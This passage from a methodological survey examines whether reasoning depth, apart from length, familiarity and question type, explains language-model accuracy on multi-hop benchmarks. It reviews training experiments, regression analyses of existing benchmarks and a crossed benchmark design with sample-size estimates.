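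| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 |

Each extra hop multiplied the data needed by ten, but by about four or five with 250 people and 10 relations. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, which fits the results, but they tested only three depths and did not look for the smallest sufficient set at two hops.

The model had read all the facts in every case, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. To find the cause, the team kept four hops but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The number of possible questions fell back to 40,000, and the original 20,000 training questions were enough. They conclude that the amount of training data needed depends on the number of combinations rather than the number of facts in a chain. Reduced depth could also explain the result, because a model can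 memorise the first two relations as a single step if they never change.

The order of training also mattered. When training started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, the model needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only modestly.

Inside the trained model, early layers looked up the first person in the chain and later layers looked up the next ones. The researchers confirmed this by replacing a layer's internal values with values from another question and watching the answer change. They also prove that the number of layers L must grow in proportion to the number of hops k:

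L ≥ k/(8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the model's pattern of attention doesn't depend on the person in the question, and it covers the worst possible set of relations. For the GPT-2 model, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, it requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The practical case for linear growth therefore rests on the lookups seen in trained models.

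Other experiments also link the number of hops to the number of layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on family stories used more of their layers for longer chains of relations. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned more hops than one with four layers, but none could answer questions with more hops than its training included. Models that run the same layers repeatedly did better, and running those layers more times at test time let them handle more hops.

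### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Yao and colleagues gave their models thousands of practice questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether the ability appears without such questions, using 64 models trained from scratch on filtered web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000.

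The test gives three people's birth years. Three more sentences each introduce a new person who shares a birth year with someone in the first group, and the question asks when one of the new people was born. All the facts are in the prompt, which is about 100 tokens long, so answering requires no facts from training. Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 percent, or 25 percent after correction for guessing, and every other model was within five points of chance. With 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements, most of the larger transformers' advantage disappeared.

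All the models could reliably find a single fact. They scored at least 99 percent when the prompt stated five birth years and asked for one of them, with no unrelated text. Much smaller models, with under 100 million parameters, can also learn multi-hop retrieval when their training data includes examples of it. This suggests that the large models' web text contained too few relevant examples, although nobody counted the two-hop examples in it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding multi-hop examples early in training.

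These were base models, tested before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so their scores are weak evidence of how finished models perform. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-hop question in ImplicitHop correctly when the prompt supplied the facts, even with reasoning turned off.

### PITA: depth and variety

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) measures the depth of a set of problems separately from its variety. Its dataset, PITA, has more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, which combines simple claims using "and", "or" and "if… then". Each statement comes with a proof or a failed search for one, written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The model has to say whether the statement is true.

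Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring changes of name or bracketing. Depth is the number of distinct stages that the proof passes through, including dead ends that a fixed search procedure explores before backing out. By that definition, PITA's depth is closer to an operation count than to the longest necessary chain. The dataset has four parts:

- **Full** uses all the connectives.
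- **Imply** uses only "if… then".
- **Or** asks whether a claim appears in a list, as in "if p, then q or r or p".
- **PHP** is based on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one.

Full and Imply are broad and shallow, while Or and PHP are narrow, and PHP is by far the deepest.

The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Some models learned to write the proof before the verdict, and others learned to give the verdict immediately. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter version on PHP and the 32-billion-parameter version on the rest.

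| Part | Direct answer | With proof | Proof attempts with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79 | 88 | 2 |
| Imply | 35 | 76 | 2 |
| Or | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| PHP | 83 | 37 | 49 |

Writing proofs helped on the broad sets and hurt on the narrow ones, by as much as 50 points on PHP. The pattern was similar in all three model families. The same reversal appeared when the team took models that had already learned to write proofs and trained them further, either on proofs or on direct answers, so seeing more text in training does not fully explain it.

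Part of the gap on Imply arises because 99 percent of the statements in the training set were true, compared with only 14 percent in the test set. The direct-answer model had learned to answer "true" too often. If true and false statements count equally, it scores 59 percent and the model that writes proofs scores 67 to 70 percent, depending on how one counts unfinished proofs, which reduces the advantage from 42 points to about ten.

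PHP's test set has the opposite imbalance, with 87 percent false statements, so always answering "false" would beat both models. The direct-answer model didn't do that, since it recognised every true statement and 81 percent of the false ones. But it may have had another shortcut, because PHP's 51,000 statements are different bracketings of only 36 conditions, and moving the brackets doesn't change whether a statement is true. If bracketings of one condition fell on both sides of the length cutoff, a model could memorise the answer for that condition. Or doesn't require a long proof, because a solver can scan the list for a matching name. Direct answers may therefore do well on these sets because of shortcuts, and the results don't show that models can carry out long proofs internally. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate depth from syntax, vocabulary or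 text length.

On PHP, the main problem for the models that wrote proofs was that nearly half of their attempts reached the 32,000-token limit without a verdict. If all of these had ended correctly, accuracy would have been 86 percent, slightly above the direct-answer model's 83 percent. A longer limit might not have helped, though. In one unfinished attempt, the correct proof would have fitted well within the limit, but the model copied it for several thousand tokens, then labelled a stage 100 instead of 59 and never recovered.

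When the researchers replayed 100 outputs from each part in Lean, 59 of the verdicts on Imply were correct, but Lean accepted all of the working for only 23 of those.

To see whether the reversal could occur elsewhere, the team trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task. Symbols form B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model must say whether one symbol leads to another. As the number of chains grew, the accuracy of direct answers on distant pairs fell in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate. Longer chains favoured direct answers. Doubling a model's width let it learn chains twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it listed a chain first. A model that lists a chain must detect one repeated symbol, which gets harder as the list grows. On PHP, the failure was that models did not finish, and the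 researchers present the chain result as a comparison rather than an explanation of that failure.

The PITA paper also warns against applying its results to models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer and lets it develop its own way of reasoning. PITA's models had to imitate fixed proofs, including the dead ends. A model free to choose its method might find a shorter proof or detect that it was repeating steps.

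### A few kinds of error

An accuracy score doesn't show which steps go wrong as chains get longer. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in the reasoning traces of four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and a story version of parity, in which the model tracks a state with two possible values through as many as 50 actions.

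In each task, one or two kinds of mistake made up most of the errors. On parity stories with 50 actions, 79 percent of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, these main errors became more common as the chains grew, while the rest stayed roughly level. Most of the decline on parity therefore came from failing to find the right item in a longer list, rather than from misjudging what an action does to the state. A longer chain has more names to confuse, so the amount of text could matter as much as the number of steps.

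The researchers traced some mistakes to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Switching off a single head often corrected the answer. An automatic version of this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 42 to 49 percent, and to 61 percent when the researchers supplied the locations of the errors. The model evidently had the information it needed for many of the steps it got wrong.

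The paper describes these chains as longer than those in training, but this is an assumption, because the experiments used public models. Qwen3-8B scored 99 percent on the parity stories, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar problems.

### Familiarity with a depth

*Internalized Experience* (2026) trained separate models, each at a single depth, and tested every model at all of those depths. In one set of generated problems, models scored 12 points higher on average at the depth they had trained on, and the advantage was largest on shallow tests. Training on long problems did not automatically prepare a model for short ones with the same rules, which suggests that depth is not the only source of difficulty.

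*Composition Collapse* (2026) shows the same effect at greater depths. It used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B on problems of chosen depths. After training on depths two, four and six, the model failed 28 percent of the time at depth six and 72 percent at depth eight. When the training also included depth eight, failures there fell to 36 percent. More intensive training without depth eight lowered them by only five points. The model could therefore learn to handle depth eight, and its earlier failures were not due to a fixed limit of its design.

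Models can sometimes solve problems that require more steps than the ones they were trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer trained by reinforcement learning to follow chains of at most four steps solved every test chain of up to eleven. Every step in that task is the same, so the model only had to keep repeating it. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained larger models on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of these, compared with 40 percent after the same kind of training on single problems.

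Models may need some practice at combining steps before reinforcement learning on multi-part problems helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had already seen two-part examples. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with other work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills was not enough for combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improved performance on them and mostly preserved the separate skills.

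Among problems of the same depth, some arrangements of steps are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The models learned to solve larger games and to use new arrangements of operations. They mastered balanced arrangements earlier than long, lopsided ones. Among solutions of equal depth, they continued to struggle with those where most of the work fell on the right-hand side of the expression. The depth labels on training problems may also matter less than they seem to. Juran and colleagues compared training problems that require every planned step with ordinary ones that allow shortcuts, and found little difference in accuracy between the two at the same labelled depth.

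Familiarity with a depth of reasoning is therefore different from familiarity with facts. Yao and colleagues' model had learned every fact but failed on three-hop questions until it had been trained on enough of them. Generated problems remove memorised facts from a benchmark, but a model can still benefit from familiarity with their depth.

### From small models to frontier ones

The numbers in these experiments don't transfer to frontier models. Yao and colleagues tested models with at most 770 million parameters and problems with at most four hops, and PITA's models learned from a single style of proof. Frontier models are trained on far more varied problems, usually with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of Juran and colleagues' problems with 13 or more mandatory steps, well beyond the depths at which most of these small models failed.

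The experiments are more useful as evidence about causes, because they show that a model can fail at a new depth for lack of training at that depth, and that more training can remove the failure. The same could be true of a frontier model, but an outside researcher can't check. A high score at depth 20 may reflect training on problems of that depth, and a low score may improve in the next version even if the model's design stays the same.

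## Statistical analyses of existing benchmarks

The exam writers, crowd workers and professionals who wrote most benchmark questions were not thinking about depth. Researchers can still label the depth of each question and estimate how accuracy changes with it, controlling for length, subject and other differences. This takes much less work than building a new benchmark, and the questions are closer to those people actually ask. But the question writers did not vary depth independently of length or subject, so the estimate depends on how these properties happen to be correlated. It also depends on how good the labels are.

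### Logistic regression

The usual tool is logistic regression, which the ProloNg team also used. It works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 75 percent means odds of 3. The formula is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where P is the chance of a right answer and the x's are properties such as depth and length. Each β is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its x rises by one and the others stay the same. The baseline α can differ for each language model and each source of questions. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 0.72 per hop, one more hop takes accuracy from 90 to 87 percent, or from 50 to 42.

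The formula assumes a different shape of decline from the compounding law. A model with a constant per-step accuracy of 0.99 has odds of 99 on one-step questions, 49 on two-step questions and 24 on four-step questions. The second step halves the odds, but the fiftieth lowers them by less than 3 percent, so no single odds ratio per step describes the curve. The logarithm of depth works better, because each doubling of the number of steps roughly halves the odds while accuracy is high.

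### Difficulty as a sum of operations

Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, has a related method called item response theory. It places the ability θ of each test-taker and the difficulty b of each question on one scale:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A question's difficulty can be defined as the ability level at which a model has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies a version of this approach to language models, and also gives each question a discrimination value, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When discrimination is low, even some strong models get the question wrong.

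In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, in which a question's difficulty is a weighted sum of the operations it needs:

b = c + Σ q(k) · η(k),

where q(k) is the number of times the question needs operation k, η(k) is the difficulty that each use adds, and c is a constant. The table applies it to three questions from earlier, with invented weights of 0.3 for a lookup and 0.6 for a comparison, and c set to zero.

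| Question | Lookups | Comparisons | Depth | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which room is the ring in? | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Which of two films came out first? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Which of ten films came out first? | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |

The ring question is the deepest and the easiest. A researcher can add depth as another column in the sum, but estimating its weight requires questions that use the same operations and differ in depth. If lookups and depth always rise together, any division of the weight between them fits the data equally well.

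Fischer's model assumes that the listed operations explain difficulty completely. Newer versions add an error term for everything else that affects difficulty, and on the widely used benchmark MMLU this term covers nearly all of the variation. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models to MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty, then tried to predict it from nine features of the wording. On questions held out from the fitting, these features explained 3.3 percent of the variation in difficulty, while the subject alone explained 13.5 percent. Noise in the difficulty estimates does not account for how little the features explained, because estimates from two separate halves of the models had a correlation of 0.99.

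One of the nine features is meant to capture reasoning depth. A program finds words that signal an operation, such as "and" or a conditional, and weights them by how demanding the researchers judged each kind to be. The score is the total weight along the heaviest path through the sentence structure. Paquin and Jain report that the performance of more capable models falls more as this score rises, even after allowing for guessing. But the score reflects a question's wording rather than the steps needed to solve it. "Is 2,147,483,647 prime?" would score very low, although checking the answer by hand takes thousands of divisions.

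Their analysis also shows how easily such data can lead to false findings. Questions on one subject share topics, authors and formats, so the 14,042 questions provide far less information than the same number of independent questions would. When the test treated every question as independent, five of the nine features seemed to relate to difficulty differently in science subjects than in other subjects. Under the strictest test, which treated whole subjects as the units, only the density of names did. A higher density of names went with harder questions in science and made no difference elsewhere.

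Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales of what they demand. Most scales cover either an ability, such as logical reasoning, or an area of knowledge. Two others cover likely confounds. Atypicality is how unlike common material a question is, and volume is high when, for example, a question asks for ten easy additions that all have to be right, even though they need no more mathematical skill than one. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. With these ratings, Zhou and colleagues could predict success on individual questions, including questions from new benchmarks, better than methods based on the text alone. However, the atypicality rating is only an informed guess about familiarity, because it is made without knowing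 what a given model was trained on.

### LURCH: depth in long documents

LURCH, which Qin and colleagues released in October 2026, is the fullest analysis of this kind that measures reasoning depth itself. It has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, each with a real text of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The researchers dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text. If a source did not mark the evidence for an answer, they had a model collect the relevant passages, and they kept the question only if another model answered it correctly from those passages in all three attempts.

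Besides context length, they measured three properties:

- **Evidence scope** is the share of the text that belongs to the evidence. The median is 0.66 percent.
- **Evidence dispersion** is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is zero when the evidence is a single block.
- **Reasoning depth** comes from a graph of steps that a language model draws from the evidence to the known answer. About 65 percent of the questions need at least two dependent steps.

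GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B answered every question three times, writing out their reasoning. The regression has a separate baseline for each source and each model. The table shows how many points the predicted score changes when a property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source and the other properties stay fixed.

| Property | All 17 sources | Nine sources where those percentiles of depth differ |
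|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −3.0 |

Averaged over all sources, depth has about as large an effect as length. But this average counts eight sources as zero because their 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are equal. In the nine sources where depth varies enough to compare, which hold 53 percent of the questions, its estimated effect is 3.0 points. The effect also differs between models, from 0.7 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.8 for Qwen3.5-4B.

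Length is unlikely to explain the depth effect, because length and depth are almost uncorrelated in LURCH (−0.01, against 0.97 in the original ProloNg programs). The source of the questions is a more serious problem. Qin and colleagues also sorted the questions within each source into three groups by depth. When their published group averages are combined over all sources, models score about 4.1 points lower on the deepest group than on the shallowest. Without SciTrek, a set of questions that require counting, sorting and comparing across scientific papers, the gap is about 0.3 points. This comparison does not adjust for length or evidence, and only 261 questions remain in the deepest group, so it could miss a real effect of two points. Still, much of the apparent effect of depth comes from one kind of task, in which deeper questions may also involve more items to count.

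The regression's margins of error, about one point either way for the depth effect over all sources, don't reflect this because they are calculated as if each question were a separate piece of evidence. The uncertainty about the effect in an eighteenth source is larger, for the same reason that MMLU's subjects matter more than its number of questions.

Length, scope, dispersion and depth also predict little about individual questions. Knowing only these four properties reduces prediction error by 0.7 percent, while knowing only the source reduces it by 4.5 percent. A small average effect can still be real, but whatever distinguishes the sources matters far more to the score.

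### Errors in the depth labels

To check the labels, Qin and colleagues had two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, draw a graph for every question. The two graphs had the same depth for 65.6 percent of questions and differed by one step for most of the rest, but the rank correlation between the depths was only 0.48. Most questions have one of a few small depths, so two annotators often match by chance, and agreement can be high even when correlation is low.

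Random errors in labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions of depth one and depth three, and a model scores 80 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second. If an annotator gives a random fifth of each group the other group's label, the model scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 percent on questions labelled "one" and 64 percent on those labelled "three". The measured gap is then 12 points instead of 20.

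Two annotators who made such errors independently would agree 68 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36. The share of the gap that remains, 0.6, is the square root of that correlation. LURCH's correlation is 0.48, so the same formula gives a remaining share of 0.69 and corrects the depth effect from 1.6 points to about 2.3. The textbook formula for random noise on a continuous scale uses the correlation itself as the remaining share and gives about 3.3 points. Neither formula fits exactly, partly because an annotator can overestimate a depth of one but can't underestimate it.

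Both corrections also assume that labeling errors are unrelated to a question's difficulty. An annotator might write more steps for a confusing question, and models might get confusing questions wrong more often. The labels would then partly measure difficulty, and the estimated effect of depth would be too large. Two annotators might both do this, which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

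Some disagreements may not be errors, because a question that someone wrote freely, unlike one from a generator, may have no single correct depth. Two people compared the two graphs for 40 questions without knowing which model drew which. On the 20 questions where the depths differed, one person found both graphs acceptable 18 times, while the other preferred Gemini's graph 14 times and GPT's three times. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's labels throughout. Models also make clear mistakes. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) tested eight models as labellers of reading-test questions and found that they had trouble identifying all the necessary evidence. A model that misses a fact will probably leave out the step that uses it.

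### Clinical records: depth tied to question type

Question type can be almost as closely tied to depth as length was in ProloNg. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) analysed 301 questions that clinicians wrote about patients' electronic records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each question with one to four hops before any model answered it. When Claude answered the questions itself, it got 31 percent of the one-hop questions and 18 percent of the four-hop questions right. The accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also declined as the number of hops rose. For Claude, each additional hop multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72.

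A typical one-hop question asks for the patient's allergies, while a typical four-hop question asks for a summary of all specialist consultations, with a list of unresolved recommendations. Of the one-hop questions, 97 percent are factual, whereas 77 percent of the four-hop questions are generative, meaning that the model has to compose something. This difference follows from the labelling rules, which define four hops as synthesis or generation from at least four sources. Many four-hop questions therefore need a lot of information but not a long chain of dependent steps. Their answers also have to be complete, which makes them easier to fail regardless of reasoning depth. The grader marked one answer wrong because it gave only one of five recommended cancer screenings.

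Basu therefore added question type to the regression. If type explained the decline, the odds ratio should have moved towards 1, but it moved further away, from 0.72 to 0.57 (95 percent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.84). Basu concludes that the mix of question types does not explain the effect. That conclusion rests on little information, as Claude's accuracy by type shows. The number of questions is in brackets, and a dash marks groups with fewer than five.

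| Question type | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30 (108) | 10 (20) | – | – |
| Comparative | – | 50 (16) | 27 (30) | 20 (20) |
| Generative | – | – | – | 18 (80) |

The 80 generative questions all have four hops, so they can't show how accuracy changes with the number of hops. The adjusted estimate comes almost entirely from the other two rows. In the factual row, it depends on 20 two-hop questions. Claude got two of them right, and four more right answers would have removed the decline.

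For everything else, the regression extrapolates. With an odds ratio of 0.57 per hop, a score of 17.5 percent on four-hop generative questions implies about 53 percent on one-hop generative questions. This estimate is well above Claude's 30 percent on one-hop factual questions, and nobody can check it because the benchmark has no one-hop generative questions. An adjusted score is therefore not necessarily more accurate than an unadjusted one.

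The comparative questions are better evidence because accuracy falls from 50 to 27 to 20 percent within a single question type. But there are only 66 of them, and the reported p-value for the trend, 0.029, comes from a one-sided test for a decline. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The records may also have lacked the answers. Basu cut them to a maximum of 8,000 characters, which shortened about 95 percent of them. At least one word of the reference answer appeared in 79 percent of the shortened records for one-hop questions and in 93 to 95 percent for the rest. This test is weak because a long reference answer has more words that could match by chance. When the test required 30 percent of the answer's words, the share was 44 percent at one hop and 39 percent at four. Records four times as long did not raise the scores, which counts against cutting as the cause of the decline. But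 a score of 31 percent on single-fact lookups suggests that the fact was often missing, which would also explain why extra reasoning hardly helped at any depth.

The labels have the same weakness as LURCH's. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same hop count for 60 percent of a 50-question sample. Three physicians who labelled the sample had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which corrects agreement for chance just as the guessing formula corrects accuracy. The physicians' majority vote matched Claude's label 94 percent of the time, so Claude followed the rules much as they did as a group, though individual physicians often differed.

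### A knowledge graph: depth tied to the source

Regression cannot separate the effects of two properties that always vary together. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models facts from Wikidata and asked 125 questions with one to six hops. All the one- and two-hop questions come from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark, and all the deeper ones come from QALD-10. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 82 at one hop to 57, 31 and 21 at two, three and four. The benchmarks differ in much more than depth, so the drop from two hops to three cannot be attributed to depth alone.

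| | LC-QuAD (1–2 hops) | QALD (3 or more hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 82 | 43 |
| Average number of correct answers per question | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Questions whose supplied facts include every answer | 76 | 16 |
| Score with the facts supplied | 71 | 27 |
| Score from memory | 23 | 43 |

When answering from memory, the models did better on the deeper questions. When given the facts they did worse, but the facts were often incomplete or wrong. For a four-hop question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the software picked the wrong Alexander and supplied facts about Alexander von Humboldt and other people.

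A regression with one term for depth and another for the benchmark could still compare one hop with two inside LC-QuAD, and three with four inside QALD. It could not separate the effect of the third hop from the effect of changing benchmarks, because neither benchmark has both two-hop and three-hop questions. Even within LC-QuAD, depth is confounded with answer completeness, since all 46 one-hop questions came with complete answers but only 30 of the 36 two-hop questions did.

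The hop counts are also doubtful. Each is the number of relations in a database query, but Canedo examined the 43 deeper queries and found that only 11 were plain sequential chains. Ten placed on a single item three or more conditions that a solver can check in parallel. Canedo warns that other studies probably have the same problem, because researchers often pool benchmarks to get a range of depths.

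A benchmark can separate the effects of hop count and retrieval difficulty by including questions at every combination of the two. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) does this with questions generated from recent news, which require two to five hops and are divided into four levels by how hard the evidence is to find. On sports news, average accuracy fell from 68 percent for two-hop questions to 48 percent for five-hop questions. On health news, it fell from 58 to 49 percent.

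The grid only partly separates the number of hops from the difficulty of the search. Lee and colleagues scored each question by the piece of evidence least similar to it, and that piece tends to be less similar when there are more pieces. They also appear to have set the column boundaries separately for each number of hops. If so, the "easy" column for five hops can contain harder searches than the "easy" column for two.

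### Visual questions that get easier with more hops

A confound can also hide or reverse a decline in accuracy. *M³-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13,125 questions about pictures, such as which country invented the sport played in the stadium shown. When the prompt included the evidence for each hop, accuracy fell steadily as hops increased. Without that evidence, accuracy dropped after one hop and then often rose.

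| Model, without evidence | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48 | 30 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 32 | 19 | 23 | 25 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the wording of the questions. Questions with more hops tend to name more people, places or things, so a model can answer partly from general knowledge without recognising what is in the picture. The scoring also gives partial credit when a model gives only some of the right answers. A regression on these scores could therefore show that extra hops improve performance, when the cause is the extra information in the question.

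In this benchmark, the number of hops is the number of pieces of evidence, and the 4,306 questions with four or more hops are also the ones with four or more entities. They typically ask for several independent facts and then combine them, for example by asking which country most of four cat breeds come from. That takes a reasoning depth of about two, not counting recognising the picture. When given full evidence, all five models in a further test did worse on these questions than on three-hop chains. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45 percent on the four-entity questions and 60 percent on the chains. In these results, accuracy therefore falls with the number of hops but rises with reasoning depth.

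### What adjustment can and cannot replace

Adjusting for a confound works when researchers have measured it accurately and its values overlap at different depths. LURCH has long and short texts at every depth, so researchers can rule out context length as the explanation. Comparing the same questions under different conditions is safer. One of Canedo's experiments skipped questions that came with too few facts, so the condition that supplied 25 facts contained shallower questions. Models scored 74 in that condition and 59 when given just the facts on the answer path. On the 77 questions common to all conditions, the scores were 74 and 75.

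Controlling for a confound with an inaccurate measure removes only part of its influence, and the rest can look like an effect of depth. This matters most for familiarity, which outside researchers can rarely measure. LURCH screens out questions that one model can answer from memory, but this does not remove differences in how well each of the tested models knows the subject.

Adding more variables to a regression can also make its estimate of the effect of depth worse. Deeper questions cause models to write longer reasoning traces, which leave more room for error, so a regression that holds trace length fixed removes that part of the effect. The regression should let the operation count vary if the aim is to learn how well a model will answer deeper questions as they normally occur, but it has to hold the count fixed if the aim is to study dependence between steps.

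These analyses are most useful for finding which properties vary with depth in realistic questions, and for checking whether an effect found in generated problems is large enough to notice in realistic ones. Before fitting a regression, researchers can count the questions at each combination of depth, type and source. If a combination has no questions, the regression can only extrapolate to it, which researchers can fix by writing questions for that combination.

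## A worked design that keeps depth, difficulty and familiarity apart

A purpose-built benchmark can avoid empty combinations by crossing its properties, so that each depth occurs equally often with every combination of the other properties. The design here has four depths (1, 2, 4 and 8), two kinds of name (real and invented) and two context lengths (short and padded), which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells.

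Difficulty isn't one of the crossed properties because the test measures it, and because question writers are poor at setting it in advance. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, found that the difficulty labels writers chose for questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for 22 language models.

### One chain in sixteen versions

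Each item starts from a chain of eight true statements:

> Cynthia Lennon's son is Julian Lennon. Julian Lennon inspired "Hey Jude". "Hey Jude" is a song by the Beatles. The Beatles formed in Liverpool. Liverpool is in England. The capital of England is London. London stands on the Thames. The Thames flows into the North Sea.

The prompt shuffles these with three decoy chains of the same length, which end at the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Tyrrhenian Sea. The question is always "Follow the statements from ___ until you reach a sea. Which sea is it?" Only the starting name changes with depth.

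| Depth | Start, real names | Start, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the Thames | the Dolven |
| 2 | London | Tarvik |
| 4 | Liverpool | Osmere |
| 8 | Cynthia Lennon | Hanna Brisk |

The invented version replaces every name in the text, decoys included, so that it reads "Tarvik stands on the Dolven" and "The Dolven flows into the Marrip Sea". The padded version spreads about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text between the statements.

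Every prompt has the same 32 statements whatever the depth, as in the shared programs of *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. The question also stays the same length. All versions of an item have the same answer, up to renaming, and the chance level is 25 percent.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else changes |
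|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 with depth 8, invented names | Text, answer, wording | Operation count, share of statements that matter |
| Real with invented names, same depth | Chain, order of statements | Recall, shortcuts, misleading associations |
| Short with padded, same depth | Statements, question | Amount of text, distance between statements |

In a plain chain the operation count always equals the depth, so separating them takes a question outside the 16 cells. The question "Which seas do the Thames, the Tiber, the Danube and the Vistula flow into?", asked about the same text, takes four lookups, like the question that starts from Liverpool, but its depth is one. If a model does much worse on the Liverpool question, the dependence between steps is a likely cause. The two questions aren't perfectly matched, because the seas question needs four answers instead of one, and guessing all four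 correctly is harder.

Depth comparisons are cleaner with invented names than with real ones, because the deeper questions in the real chain also add less familiar facts, such as the name of Cynthia Lennon's son. Asking about each of the eight links separately shows how much this matters. Each of these questions should be asked with the text, to measure single-step accuracy, and without it, to check which facts the model already knows.

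The gap between results with real and invented names combines the helpful and misleading effects of real names. A model that associates Cynthia Lennon with England can skip the first five links. But a model might also wrongly answer "the Irish Sea" from memory, because Liverpool is a port there. The benefit of real names that Detkov and colleagues found is ambiguous for the same reason. Padding has a similar problem, which another version could resolve by putting all the unrelated text before the statements instead of between them.

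None of these comparisons removes familiarity with depth itself, which can affect scores even with invented names.

### How many questions each cell needs

If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this standard error with every score. At 50 percent accuracy, the interval extends about 15 points either way with 40 questions per cell, and about 5 points with 400.

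The formula fails for small cells and extreme scores. A model that gets 40 out of 40 right, as often happens in shallow cells, has a calculated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives 91 to 100 percent for a score of 40 out of 40.

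Comparing two cells takes more questions than measuring one. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of questions per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, n is about 390. The number changes when a comparison averages over several cells or asks whether one effect is larger than another.

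| What the test has to detect | Questions per cell |
|---|---|
| A 10-point difference between two cells | 390 |
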